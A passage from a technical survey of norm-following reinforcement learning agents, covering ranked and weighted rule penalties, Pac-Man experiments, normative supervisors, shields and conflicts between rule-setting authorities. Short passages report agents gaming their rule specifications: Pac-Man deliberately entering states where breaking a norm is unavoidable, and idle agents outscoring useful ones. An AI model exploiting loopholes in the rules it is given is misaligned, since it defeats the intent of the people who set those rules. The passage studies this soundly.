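None of these guarantees covers the agent's behaviour during training. Skalse and colleagues say explicitly that their methods produce a safe policy only at the end. The guarantees also assume that somebody has ranked the rules and that the ranking suits every situation the agent will meet. Tulcan addresses the second assumption with a value-based version of the ordered bolt, which lets the agent break a norm when the human values behind the norms justify it.

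## Relaxed priorities and the Pac-Man experiments

A strict ranking can make an agent useless when almost everything it does carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues raised this objection in 2026, using the example of a self-driving car whose top rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage, where there is no such risk. It does so however small the risk of a trip is, and regardless of what its passengers ask for or its lower-ranked rules require.

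### When the objection holds

The objection holds only if doing nothing useful is safer than doing something useful. If the risk of a breach is the same whatever the agent does, all policies tie on the top rule and the lower rules decide among them. Idleness also doesn't satisfy a top rule that requires action. The merchant's top rule was to reach the market before sunset, so it could not stay at home. The objection is strongest against prohibitions, because an agent that does nothing usually obeys them. It fits the grid world of Skalse and colleagues, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction and the safest method earned no reward.

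Weighted penalties can also make an agent stop moving. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) trained a simulated car on a weighted sum of its objectives. Its collision rate fell for a while, but only because it had learned to stop in the middle of the road and wait for the traffic to clear. With weights, a large enough reward for driving would get such a car moving again, whereas no reward could do so under a strict ranking.

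Philosophers know the problem from ethical theories in which some duties always outrank others. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how likely a breach must be before the higher duty takes over. The threshold has to fall somewhere between any chance at all, which would forbid almost everything, and certainty, which would mean the duty almost never applies because almost nothing is certain.

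### Would a tolerance be enough?

A threshold would let the car leave the garage. Tercan and Prabhu distinguish an absolute threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from a slack, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route allows. For the car, an absolute threshold might allow any collision risk below one in a million, while a slack might allow any risk within one in a million of the safest option's. Either would allow a trip with a risk of 0.8 in a million.

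However, the builder now has to choose a threshold, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary, and decide what it applies to. One trip passes the test, but two trips together carry a risk of 1.6 in a million and fail it. Huemer makes this objection to thresholds in ethics, arguing that a theory can permit each of two acts, whether or not the agent performs the other, and still forbid doing both. The car can drive every day if the builder applies the threshold to each trip, but only once a week if the builder applies it to each week.

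Absolute thresholds also cause a problem when a learner applies them at every step. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal square and its second is to avoid bad squares. The agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, every action except the last step into the goal is worth less than the threshold, so the agent pursues only the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards, so it never has a reason to go there.

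Li and Czarnecki also warn that policies learned with fixed thresholds can be arbitrarily bad, and they used a slack instead. They ranked valid lane changes first, then safety, traffic rules, and finally comfort and speed. Their car collided in 10.9% of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 32.9% for the car trained on a weighted sum. A version that also estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately collided in 3.6%. The slack did not stop the car from driving, but they had to fine-tune it by hand for the safety objective.

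Some philosophers think strict priorities can survive if people may ignore very small risks. Chad Lee-Stronach defends strict priorities in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), and Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits him with introducing this solution. Smith gives the example of a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Many people would make the trip despite the risk of a fatal accident, even though they think no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Smith proposes to define negligible risks by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. This would be hard to apply to a reinforcement learner, which estimates averages and has no separate measure of what is normal.

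### Scoring whole policies

The alternative that Neufeld and colleagues propose has no threshold. They give each trained policy a score, ζ (zeta), and call the policy with the highest score "approximately ideal". A builder can choose any scoring function. Theirs is

ζ = (average reward / highest possible reward) + Σ b^w(i) · (1 − average breaches of rule i / most possible breaches of rule i).

The first term measures how well the agent does its task. Each rule then adds a compliance figure multiplied by b raised to the power w(i), where w(i) is the rank of rule i and a higher number means a more important rule. The compliance figure is 1 if the agent never breaks the rule and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. Two rules can share a rank.

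Neufeld and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Sherali and Soyster, which implies that a large enough b reproduces the strict ranking if some policy satisfies it. They choose a much smaller b so that a large improvement on a low-ranked rule can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

The car shows how the choice depends on b. Suppose it gets one trip request each day, the collision rule has rank 2, and a rule to carry out requested trips has rank 1. In the garage, the car has no collisions but misses every trip and earns no reward. If it drives, it collides on 1% of days, misses 5% of trips and earns 90% of the highest possible reward (these figures are made up). The garage policy then scores b², and the driving policy scores 0.9 + 0.95b + 0.99b².

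| b | Stay in the garage | Drive | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.84 | Drive |
| 10 | 100 | 109.4 | Drive |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,995.9 | Stay in the garage |

The preference changes when b is about 96. If driving caused a collision on only one day in a thousand, the preference would change at about 951, so a suitable b depends on how risky the environment is.

A small b can also be far too permissive. With b = 10, the car would still drive if it collided on 10% of days. In this example, one collision counts as much as b missed trips, so b sets an exchange rate, as penalties do, but the builder has the advantage of choosing one number for the whole ranking instead of a separate weight for every rule.

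### Searching for the penalties

The score compares agents only after training. During training, each agent still learns from penalties, so the builder has to find penalties that produce a policy with a high score. The convex hull calculation that Neufeld and colleagues used in 2025 would be infeasible in an environment as large as Pac-Man, so the 2026 method searches by sampling:

1. A program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each rule.
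2. It trains five policies with these penalties and runs each for 1,000 episodes.
3. It calculates the average score ζ, with b set to 10.
4. It uses the results so far to pick more promising penalties, and repeats the process for 100 trials in total.

The builder keeps the penalties with the highest score. Unlike the convex hull calculation, this search needs no model of the environment, but it takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trains each policy for that long takes about 2,500 core-hours for a single set of rules.

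Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the merchant as a check. The search returned different penalties from the earlier algorithm, which looks for the smallest penalties that work, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### The game, the rules and the learners

In Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* recommends the game for such tests because it is a closed environment with simple mechanics, and researchers can easily add conflicting norms to it.

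In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), chance could also lead Pac-Man to eat a ghost, even though the rules forbade every move that might result in it.

Neufeld and colleagues used a small maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Two larger "power pellets" temporarily scare the ghosts. While the ghosts are scared, Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each, up to four times per game. The highest possible score is 1,795.

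They combined four norms into six sets:

- Vegan: never eat a ghost.
- Permission: eating the blue ghost is allowed. Together with the vegan norm, this makes Pac-Man "vegetarian".
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn (a contrary-to-duty obligation).

The game has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the researchers used neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action and learns from a large store of recent experiences. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and limits how much each update can change them. Both received 83 features of the game and the current automaton states.

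The researchers searched for penalties using whichever learner did better in preliminary tests, then used the same penalties for the other learner. For the final results, they trained 20 new policies for each combination of learner and penalties and ran each policy for 10,000 games.

### Rules that Pac-Man can follow

Without a bolt, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game and won about 85% of games. With the vegan norm, both ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games. DQN's average score fell from 1,490 to 869, mostly because it no longer earned points for ghosts, but it won 93% of its games.

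The permission worked well for DQN, which ate the blue ghost 1.90 times per game and the forbidden orange one only 0.05 times. PPO ate the orange ghost even less often, but it also gave up much of what its rules allowed, eating the blue ghost only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.82 without a bolt. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart.

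With only the hungry norm, PPO missed the deadline in 5.6% of games, compared with 73% without a bolt, and DQN missed it in 12%, compared with 65%.

### Rules that conflict

When the bolt contains both the vegan and hungry norms, Pac-Man has to break one of them in any game where it scores 100 points. The hungry norm ranks higher, so the best way to play a normal game is to eat exactly one ghost early.

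| Norms | Learner | Hungry breaches per game | Vegan breaches per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

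The PPO agent came close to the intended compromise. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost after missing the deadline.

DQN behaved quite differently under the same penalties, breaking the hungry norm in 41% of games and the vegan norm in at most 9%. It therefore broke neither in at least half of its games, which is possible only if Pac-Man never reached 100 points in those games. The hungry norm is broken only when its deadline arrives, so an agent can avoid the penalty if the game ends first, just as the merchant might if the episode ended before sunset. The averages don't show whether the agents had learned to keep their scores low or lost early.

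DQN can handle this conflict, since it won 77% of games once the bolt included the pause norm and a new set of penalties. The researchers had used PPO to search for both sets of penalties, so the first set may have suited DQN badly.

The low-scoring games also reveal a weakness in the score ζ, and Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss this weakness. A Pac-Man that stands still until a ghost catches it breaks neither norm. With b = 10 and the hungry norm at rank 2, its ζ is about 109.7, even after it loses 500 game points, while the trained PPO agents have a ζ of about 104.3. The relaxed ranking therefore still places the motionless Pac-Man, the equivalent of the car in the garage, above the trained agents. The PPO agents would score higher only if b were below about 2.3.

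The reason is that b = 10 penalizes breaches very heavily. By the formula, one missed deadline lowers the score as much as losing 179,500 game points, and one eaten ghost as much as losing about 4,490. Presumably, none of the search's trials reliably produced a motionless Pac-Man, so the search did not select one. PPO's good result may therefore be due as much to the limits of the search and the training as to the score.

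### How much depends on b

Neufeld and colleagues tested the choice of b on the set with the hungry norm, the vegan norm and the permission. They took the penalties from their 100 trials and worked out which would have been best for other values of b. The best penalties change at b values of about 6.9, 11.5 and 61. As b rises, the agents miss the deadline slightly less often but eat the forbidden orange ghost much more often. This supports the case for a small b, although the search optimized for b = 10 and may have missed better penalties for other values.

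Two of the final results for these norms show the same trade-off. One comes from PPO, and the other from DQN with an alternative set of penalties:

| | PPO | DQN, alternative penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry breaches per game | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.400 | 0.052 |
| Average score | 1,194 | 1,182 |
| ζ with b = 3 | 11.63 | 11.88 |
| ζ with b = 10 | 103.84 | 102.64 |

PPO eats about 12 more orange ghosts than DQN for every missed deadline it avoids. Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost at most twice per game, so one missed deadline counts as much as eating 2b orange ghosts. PPO is preferable when b is above about 5.9, and DQN is preferable below that. Someone who considers PPO's record clearly worse would have to reject b = 10.

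The search can also miss better penalties. With the penalties it selected for DQN, the agents missed the deadline in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. The alternative penalties more than halved both figures and lowered the average score by only about 40 points. Each trial trained just five policies, so luck may have influenced which penalties the search selected.

### Images and earlier methods

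The researchers also trained DQN on images of the game instead of prepared features, though it still received the automaton states. The agent followed the vegan norm almost perfectly. With the permission, it ate the orange ghost 0.10 times per game, about twice as often as with features, because scared ghosts turn very pale and are hard to tell apart. With the hungry norm alone, it won only 65% of games, although the best trial reached 86%.

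Training on images failed to produce good policies for any set that combined the hungry and vegan norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the penalty. An agent that avoids ghosts receives the hungry penalty only when its score reaches 100, so it has trouble connecting the penalty with its earlier choices.

The Pac-Man experiments compared restraining bolts with two earlier methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which use logic-based planning to correct an agent's decisions. For the vegan norm, DQN with a restraining bolt had 0.009 breaches per game, compared with 0.06 for OFTEN-DEEPRL and 0.19 for policy fixes, and it won more games. With the permission, DQN scored higher than OFTEN-DEEPRL but had more breaches per game (0.05 compared with 0.03). The restraining bolts needed more training games, while the earlier methods needed an abstract model of the environment.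 The comparison covers only these two sets of norms, so it provides no evidence about which method handles conflicts best.

### What one maze can show

The experiments show that a deep learner without a model of the game can find a sensible compromise between two conflicting norms, and even follow a third that applies only after a breach. They do not directly compare the relaxed ranking with a strict one, because calculating the strict policy would take too long. The case against strict ranking in Pac-Man is based on what happens as b grows.

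All the games take place in one maze with at most three norms and a permission. The same researchers wrote the norms, ranked them and chose b. Neufeld and colleagues expect the search to work with more norms, perhaps with modestly more trials, but they have not tested this. They plan to try larger sets of norms in settings such as autonomous driving.

The agent also receives correct information about every relevant event in the game. A robot that had to recognise events from camera images would sometimes be penalised for a breach that never happened, or not penalised for a real one. Neufeld and colleagues warn that such errors can slow down learning and make the resulting policy worse. When rules conflict, the errors could also change which rule the agent breaks. If a sensor missed half of all breaches of one rule, the effective penalty for breaking that rule would be halved.

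## Suspending a rule or removing actions

When rules conflict, an agent trained with penalties learns from its rewards which one to break. Other methods settle the conflict by explicit reasoning. A planner can work out in advance when to suspend a rule, or a separate program can remove actions from the agent's list before the agent chooses one.

### Suspending a rule at a cost

Suppose the robot at the cocktail party hands alcohol to a minor once and otherwise behaves well. If one removes that step from the record of the evening, the rest satisfies the rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz use this idea to measure breaches. As Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, defines it, the violation cost of a run is the size of the smallest set of steps one must remove to make the run satisfy the rule, with later steps discounted. For several rules, the total cost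 of a run τ is

w₁ · Viol₁(τ) + … + w_N · Viol_N(τ),

where wᵢ is the importance of rule i.

Suppose the fire-safety rule forbids being in the corridor and has a weight of 3, while the pharmacy's rule forbids carrying overdue medicine and has a weight of 1. (The hospital figures in this section are made up, and this example ignores discounting.) Crossing the corridor takes two steps, so the penalty is 6. If the permitted route makes the delivery five steps late, its penalty is 5, and the robot takes that route and delivers late. If the permitted route makes the delivery eight steps late, its penalty is 8, and the robot uses the corridor. The violation specification for a missed deadline would count one breach whether the delivery was five or eight steps late.

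To find the policy with the lowest expected cost, the planner builds an automaton for each rule and combines them with the MDP, much as a restraining bolt does. It uses Rabin automata, which can judge runs that never end. Removing a step for one rule means that its automaton skips the step. At each step, the planner therefore chooses an action a and a set K of rules to suspend. One can write the lowest expected cost from state x as

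V(x) = min over a and K of [Σ wᵢ + γ Σ P_K(x, a, x′) · V(x′)].

The first sum covers the suspended rules, and the second covers all next states x′. P_K is the transition probability when the automata of the suspended rules stay in their current states. The planner can't always avoid suspending rules, because the automata must accept the run in the end. A suspended rule applies again at the next step, just as a maintenance obligation applies again after Neufeld and colleagues reset its automaton.

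This cost contains no task reward. Raising the delivery reward from 100 to 120 sent the robot into the corridor in the earlier example with penalties, but it would make no difference here unless the builder wrote the task as another rule. The weights still determine how rule violations trade off, with one step in the corridor counting as much as three late steps.

Removing steps can repair a run that contains a forbidden event, but not one that lacks a required event. If Anna never gets a drink, no shortened version of the evening satisfies ◇d. The definition gives such a run no finite cost, so a builder would need an extra convention, such as assigning a cost to every step.

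Kasenberg counts norms as conflicting only when the probability of obeying all of them is zero. If the lift works on 80% of days, the two hospital rules do not conflict over a single day. They do conflict over an endless series of days, because the lift will eventually fail.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning task. Kasenberg reports that in every simulated domain they tried, the agent's behaviour matched their intuition about what was right given the rules and weights. These results show that the calculation works on small problems, but the researchers' own intuition is a weak standard for judging a compromise. The method also requires the transition probabilities, and each added automaton multiplies the number of states, as with restraining bolts.

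The weights can be learned from observed behaviour instead of guessed. Kasenberg describes a companion algorithm that takes a set of rules and searches for the weights under which the planner's best policy comes closest to that behaviour.

### Minimum-violation planning

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is a form of minimum-violation planning. Jana Tumova and colleagues worked on an earlier version in 2013, for self-driving cars that cannot reach their destination without breaking a traffic rule. Their planner breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for as short a time as possible.

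Planning ahead matters because the least harmful action now may lead to worse breaches later. Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) point out that an agent may decide to break a norm to avoid a more serious violation later, and that limited resources can make full compliance impossible.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, consider an agent that faces a single decision and so needs no plan. They look for the decision whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. Under certain conditions, they can translate this search into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some formulas must hold and a solver minimises the total weight of the others that fail. In their logic, an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

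Engesser and Ciabattoni also distinguish the best decision given what the agent believes from the best decision given the facts. If the party robot wrongly believes that Anna is an adult, serving her a beer may be the best decision given its beliefs but not given the facts. They give conditions under which the two coincide.

### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the normative supervisor in 2021, a program that sits between an agent's sensors and its policy. At each step it translates the current fluents and the norms into logical rules, and the theorem prover SPINdle works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden. The supervisor deletes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

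The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic to handle conflicting norms. In this logic, a rule normally holds, but a conflicting rule can defeat it. A superiority relation, written >, determines which of two conflicting rules wins. In standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, two contradictory obligations would make everything obligatory, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* explains.

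Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot must use the corridor when it carries urgent medicine:

- r₁: the corridor is forbidden.
- r₂: if the medicine is urgent, the corridor is obligatory.
- r₂ > r₁.

The robot is carrying urgent medicine. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Rule r₂ applies, which gives an argument for the obligation to use the corridor.
2. Rule r₁ also applies, which gives an argument against it.
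3. Since r₂ > r₁, the argument from r₂ defeats the one from r₁.

The prover concludes that the corridor is obligatory. If the medicine were not urgent, r₂ would not apply and the prover would conclude that the corridor is forbidden.

If nobody has stated which rule is superior, each argument blocks the other, and the prover derives neither the obligation nor the prohibition. The supervisor leaves the corridor on the list, so the robot chooses according to its Q-values. The log shows no violation either, because the prover has derived no obligation that the robot could violate. Under these rules of proof, the supervisor can therefore treat an unsettled conflict as if it were permission.

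Stating which rule is superior also has the side effect that the supervisor doesn't count the defeated rule as violated. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. There is no reason to punish the parent for speeding. If an agent caused the conflict, the smaller penalty mentioned earlier for overridden norms might be appropriate, but the logic does not distinguish that case from the parent's.

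The superiority relation also works only between rules with contradictory conclusions. "Stay out of the corridor" and "deliver on time" do not contradict each other as formulas, so ranking them has no effect. Neufeld acknowledges this gap and suggests weighting violations as a possible remedy. The logic has no temporal operators, so the supervisor can't reason about a deadline before it arrives.

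### When no action complies

If every action is forbidden, the supervisor counts how many applicable norms each action conflicts with and keeps the actions with the lowest count.

In a Pac-Man maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, the supervisor enforced the vegan norm on an agent that had trained without it. The agent ate an average of 0.04 ghosts per game, down from about 1.7, and still won about 91% of games. In nearly all the remaining breaches, Pac-Man was trapped in a passage between two scared ghosts. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it did not stop Pac-Man from entering the passage.

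Filtering can also leave an agent stuck. When Neufeld and colleagues set the supervisor to keep Pac-Man away from the power pellets, Pac-Man won only 13.9% of games, although it could have won without eating any. The trained policy kept ranking the blocked move first. Sometimes the move ranked second was to stand still, and Pac-Man then stayed in place until the situation changed or a ghost caught it.

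Training with the norms reduces this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld tested the vegan norm on a 3-by-5 grid with one ghost. The agent trained for 9,000 games, either on the game alone or with a penalty whenever it chose a forbidden action.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
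| Game only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game and norm | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game and norm | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor worked best with an agent that already expected the supervisor's restrictions. Penalties and filters are therefore compatible, and one could presumably add a supervisor to an agent with a restraining bolt.

### Counting violations

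The penalty in that experiment was the same however many norms an action violated, which causes trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. The pacifist merchant broke the rule against dangerous squares whether it fought the bandits or unloaded its goods, so both actions received the same penalty. The merchant chose to fight because that was better for its task.

In 2024, Neufeld added violation counting. When the merchant is under attack, fighting violates two norms and unloading violates one. The agent now selects its action in three rounds:

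1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected discounted steps on which it violates any norm.
2. Of these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms right now.
3. Of these, it picks the best one for its task.

The merchant now unloaded its goods. In another version of the map, avoiding the second dangerous square would have forced the merchant through two more later. It entered the second square, although it could have avoided this breach, and so committed fewer breaches in total. A supervisor that only filtered the current actions would have steered it away from that square.

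The first round counts the steps at which the agent violates any norm, regardless of how many it violates at each step. Ignoring discounting, the agent therefore takes a route that breaks five norms in a single step over one that breaks one norm in each of two steps. The number of norms violated only breaks ties, and every norm counts equally. Both points follow from the definitions, and the merchant experiments do not test them.

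### What the reasoning costs

In the larger Pac-Man maze, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive conclusions from a theory that rarely had more than 50 rules. Looking for the lesser evil took 46 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for the game but slow for training, which can require millions of steps.

Neufeld therefore proposed a normative filter, a table that lists the number of violations for every combination of fluents and actions. For the merchant, the table took about half a second to compute and reduced training time by 99.5%. But the table doubles in size with each fluent the norms mention, so with 20 fluents and five actions it has more than five million entries.

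*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* replaces the SPINdle solver with answer-set programming (ASP), in which a programmer states rules and constraints and a solver finds the best solutions. With the vegan norm, the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds, and Pac-Man ate slightly fewer ghosts.

Each obligation in this version has a level and a weight. Obligations on a higher level always take priority over those on a lower one, and weights settle conflicts within a level. If one obligation matters as much as three smaller ones together, the designer can put all four on the same level and give them weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1.

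### Shields and action masks

An action mask is a function that returns the permitted actions for each state. A shield is a mask that a program computes in advance from a temporal formula and a simplified model of the environment. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018.

For a rule that forbids something, the program marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a lost state. It therefore accounts for later steps, whereas the supervisor checks one step at a time.

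A shield for one rule does not account for the others. Suppose the hospital robot starts in the lobby with six steps left until the pharmacy's deadline. It can go east and reach the ward by a permitted route in six steps. It can also go one step west to a junction. From the junction, it can reach the ward in four steps through the forbidden corridor or in eight by a ramp, or it can return to the lobby in one step.

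| Place | Steps left | Fire-safety mask permits | Pharmacy mask permits | Both permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 6 | east, west | east, west | east, west |
| Junction | 5 | ramp, back | corridor | nothing |

In the lobby, both masks permit going west, the fire-safety mask because the robot can still take the ramp and the pharmacy mask because it can still take the corridor. At the junction, each mask permits at least one action, but there is no action that both permit.

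A joint shield for the two rules would avoid this by marking the junction as lost and sending the robot east. The intersection of separate masks can therefore permit actions that a joint shield would forbid. If there were no route to the east, the lobby would be lost too, and no joint shield could enforce both rules. The program would detect this before the robot moved.

At the junction, the normative supervisor would instead remove the corridor as an option and leave the ramp and the way back, because no medicine is overdue yet. The robot would then be late. Fire safety would take priority only because that rule would be broken first, even though nobody had ranked the two rules.

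### What to do when nothing is permitted

A program that combines separate masks needs a fallback for states like the junction:

| Fallback | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Drop the pharmacy mask | Goes back or takes the ramp, and delivers late |
| Drop the fire-safety mask | Uses the corridor |
| Choose the action that breaks the fewest rules | Finds a tie, since each action breaks one rule, and follows its task reward |
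| Wait for a person to decide | Stays out of the corridor, but is late if nobody answers in time |

Waiting favours prohibitions over deadlines. In the tie, the robot would probably use the corridor because it is the fastest route.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* includes a constraint that prevents the norms from forbidding every action at once. When they otherwise would, the solver drops obligations, starting at the lowest level. In one test, protecting the blue ghost had a higher level than protecting the orange one. Pac-Man ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game, which fits those levels.

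A fallback can also become a loophole if the agent learns while the masks are active. If the robot may use the corridor whenever the masks rule out everything else, it has a reason to go to the junction on purpose. This is an inference, but a Pac-Man experiment by Neufeld and colleagues is consistent with it. They let Pac-Man eat ghosts freely once it had broken the vegan norm. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games, whereas it ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the plain vegan norm. They suggest that the extra points taught the agent to enter situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

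### Policy fixes

Sebastian Adam and Thomas Eiter's policy fixes (2025) correct a trained policy only when it is about to break a norm. An answer set programming (ASP) solver then searches for a short plan that avoids the violation or minimizes its penalty. Developers can therefore add norms after training without retraining the agent.

The further such a planner looks ahead, the earlier it detects a conflict. Looking six steps ahead from the lobby, it can predict that going west leads to a breach. With only two steps, it predicts that the robot will enter the corridor but not that the other route misses the deadline, so it would send the robot back and make it late.

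### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | When the conflict becomes visible | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending rules at a cost | Transition probabilities | During planning, before the agent acts | The weights |
| Normative supervisor | The current fluents and the norms | When no action complies, or never if two contradictory rules have no ranking | Which rule is superior, and how to count breaches |
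| Joint shield | A simplified model of the environment | When the program computes the shield | Which rule to drop if no shield exists |
| Separate masks | A model for each shield | When the agent reaches a state with no permitted action | The fallback |
| Policy fixes | A simplified model of the environment | When a breach comes within the planning horizon | The costs and the horizon |

Separate masks let independent authorities each compute a mask from their own fluents, without having to agree on a scale for penalties or reveal their rules to one another. The program can apply the masks in any order and get the same result. But the authorities then have no agreed way to settle a conflict, and may not discover this until the robot is at the junction. The published work tests masks and supervisors with one set of norms from one group of designers, so this account of independent authorities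 is also an inference.

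## Several authorities: who sets the weights and the ranking

Someone has to choose the penalties, the ranking or the fallback. A designer who writes every rule can compare the rules and adjust them together. If the fire-safety office and the pharmacy write their rules separately, each may be unaware of the other's choices, and when the rules conflict, the robot may behave in a way that neither of them chose.

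### Penalties that work separately

An authority setting the penalty for De Giacomo and colleagues' bolt needs to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, so it doesn't have to consult other authorities. In their experiments, each agent had only one bolt. The following example applies the same approach to two authorities. It is inferred from the reward formula and uses made-up figures and no discounting.

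The hospital robot earns a reward of 100 for each delivery. Using the forbidden corridor saves time worth another 20, and running late lets the robot collect extra orders worth another 80. Each authority sets its penalty at twice what the robot could gain by breaking that authority's rule, so the penalty is 40 for using the corridor and 160 for lateness. Both penalties work on ordinary days, because the robot earns 100 by obeying both rules, 80 by using the corridor and 20 by delivering late.

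When the lift fails, the robot has to break one rule, and it uses the corridor because 80 is more than 20. The pharmacy's penalty is larger because the robot has more to gain from being late, not because anyone decided that punctuality matters more than fire safety. If the pharmacy had set its penalty 10% above that gain, at 88, the robot would still be punctual on ordinary days. But when the lift fails, a late delivery would be worth 92, so the robot would deliver late.

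Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, show a similar effect with moral theories instead of authorities. In their simplest test, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. A utilitarian reward function subtracts 1 for each person harmed. A deontological reward function, which judges actions by rules, subtracts 1 if the agent diverts the trolley. The agent maximises the sum of the two, weighted by its credence (degree of belief) in each theory.

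For X = 5, the formula makes the agent divert the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Multiplying the deontological rewards by ten raises this threshold to about 71%, even though it doesn't change how actions rank under deontology. Two authorities that set their reward scales separately can unintentionally shift the outcome in the same way.

### Penalties that escalate

Suppose each authority doubles its penalty whenever it sees the robot breaking its rule. The robot can also refuse an order, which earns nothing and breaks no rule. On days when the lift fails, its options are then worth:

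| Change | Corridor penalty | Lateness penalty | Use the corridor | Deliver late | Refuse | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | 40 | 160 | 80 | 20 | 0 | Corridor |
| Fire-safety office doubles | 80 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 0 | Corridor |
| Fire-safety office doubles again | 160 | 160 | −40 | 20 | 0 | Late |
| Pharmacy doubles | 160 | 320 | −40 | −140 | 0 | Refuse |

The escalation stops there because neither authority sees any more breaches. Both might conclude that their penalties work, although the patients get no medicine on those days. If the robot could not refuse, the pharmacy's last change would send it back into the corridor, and each further doubling would reverse its choice again.

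An authority that expects a conflict can also inflate its penalty from the start, since exaggeration has no downside for it in a weighted sum. A strict ranking makes the size of the penalty irrelevant, but it gives the top-ranked authority a reason to write its rule too broadly. For example, the fire-safety office could add a ban on noisy driving to its corridor rule, and the ban would then take priority over every delivery deadline. These incentives are also inferences, not experimental findings.

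### Different words for the same event

Authorities can disagree without noticing because each judges the robot on its own fluents. Suppose the pharmacy and the ward both use a fluent called Delivered. The pharmacy's becomes true when the robot docks at the ward, and the ward's when a nurse scans the package. The pharmacy requires delivery by ten o'clock, and the ward forbids the robot to leave before delivery.

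If the robot docks at 9:58 and leaves a minute later with the package unscanned, the pharmacy records a punctual delivery and the ward records a breach. Comparing the two formulas would not reveal the problem, because they appear to describe the same event. If a builder merged the two fluents because they share a name, that would make matters worse, since one authority would then judge the robot on the other's event.

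Two authorities can also penalise the same event under different names. Suppose an infection-control office sets a penalty of 70 for passing the isolation rooms, which are in the forbidden corridor. With the original penalties, each trip through the corridor now incurs a penalty of 40 + 70 = 110. When the lift fails, using the corridor is worth 10 and delivering late is worth 20, so the robot delivers late, and the infection-control office has unknowingly settled the dispute between the other two authorities.

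The builder could look for such mismatches by recording every authority's fluents during the same test runs. Two fluents that share a name but differ at some step probably describe different events, while two that are always true together may describe the same event under different names. The comparison only covers situations that occur in the test runs, and the authorities would have to share their records.

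### The higher, later or more specific rule

Lawyers traditionally resolve a conflict between rules by favoring the rule from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later rule (*lex posterior*), or the more specific rule (*lex specialis*). According to *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024), software for groups of agents commonly applies these principles repeatedly until no conflict remains.

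Olson and colleagues build a logic that handles some of these conflicts automatically. Suppose someone tells you that you must help cook on Monday, and later that you must not help cook in the morning. They prove that, for Monday morning, the logic derives only the prohibition, because the later statement blocks the conclusions drawn from the earlier one.

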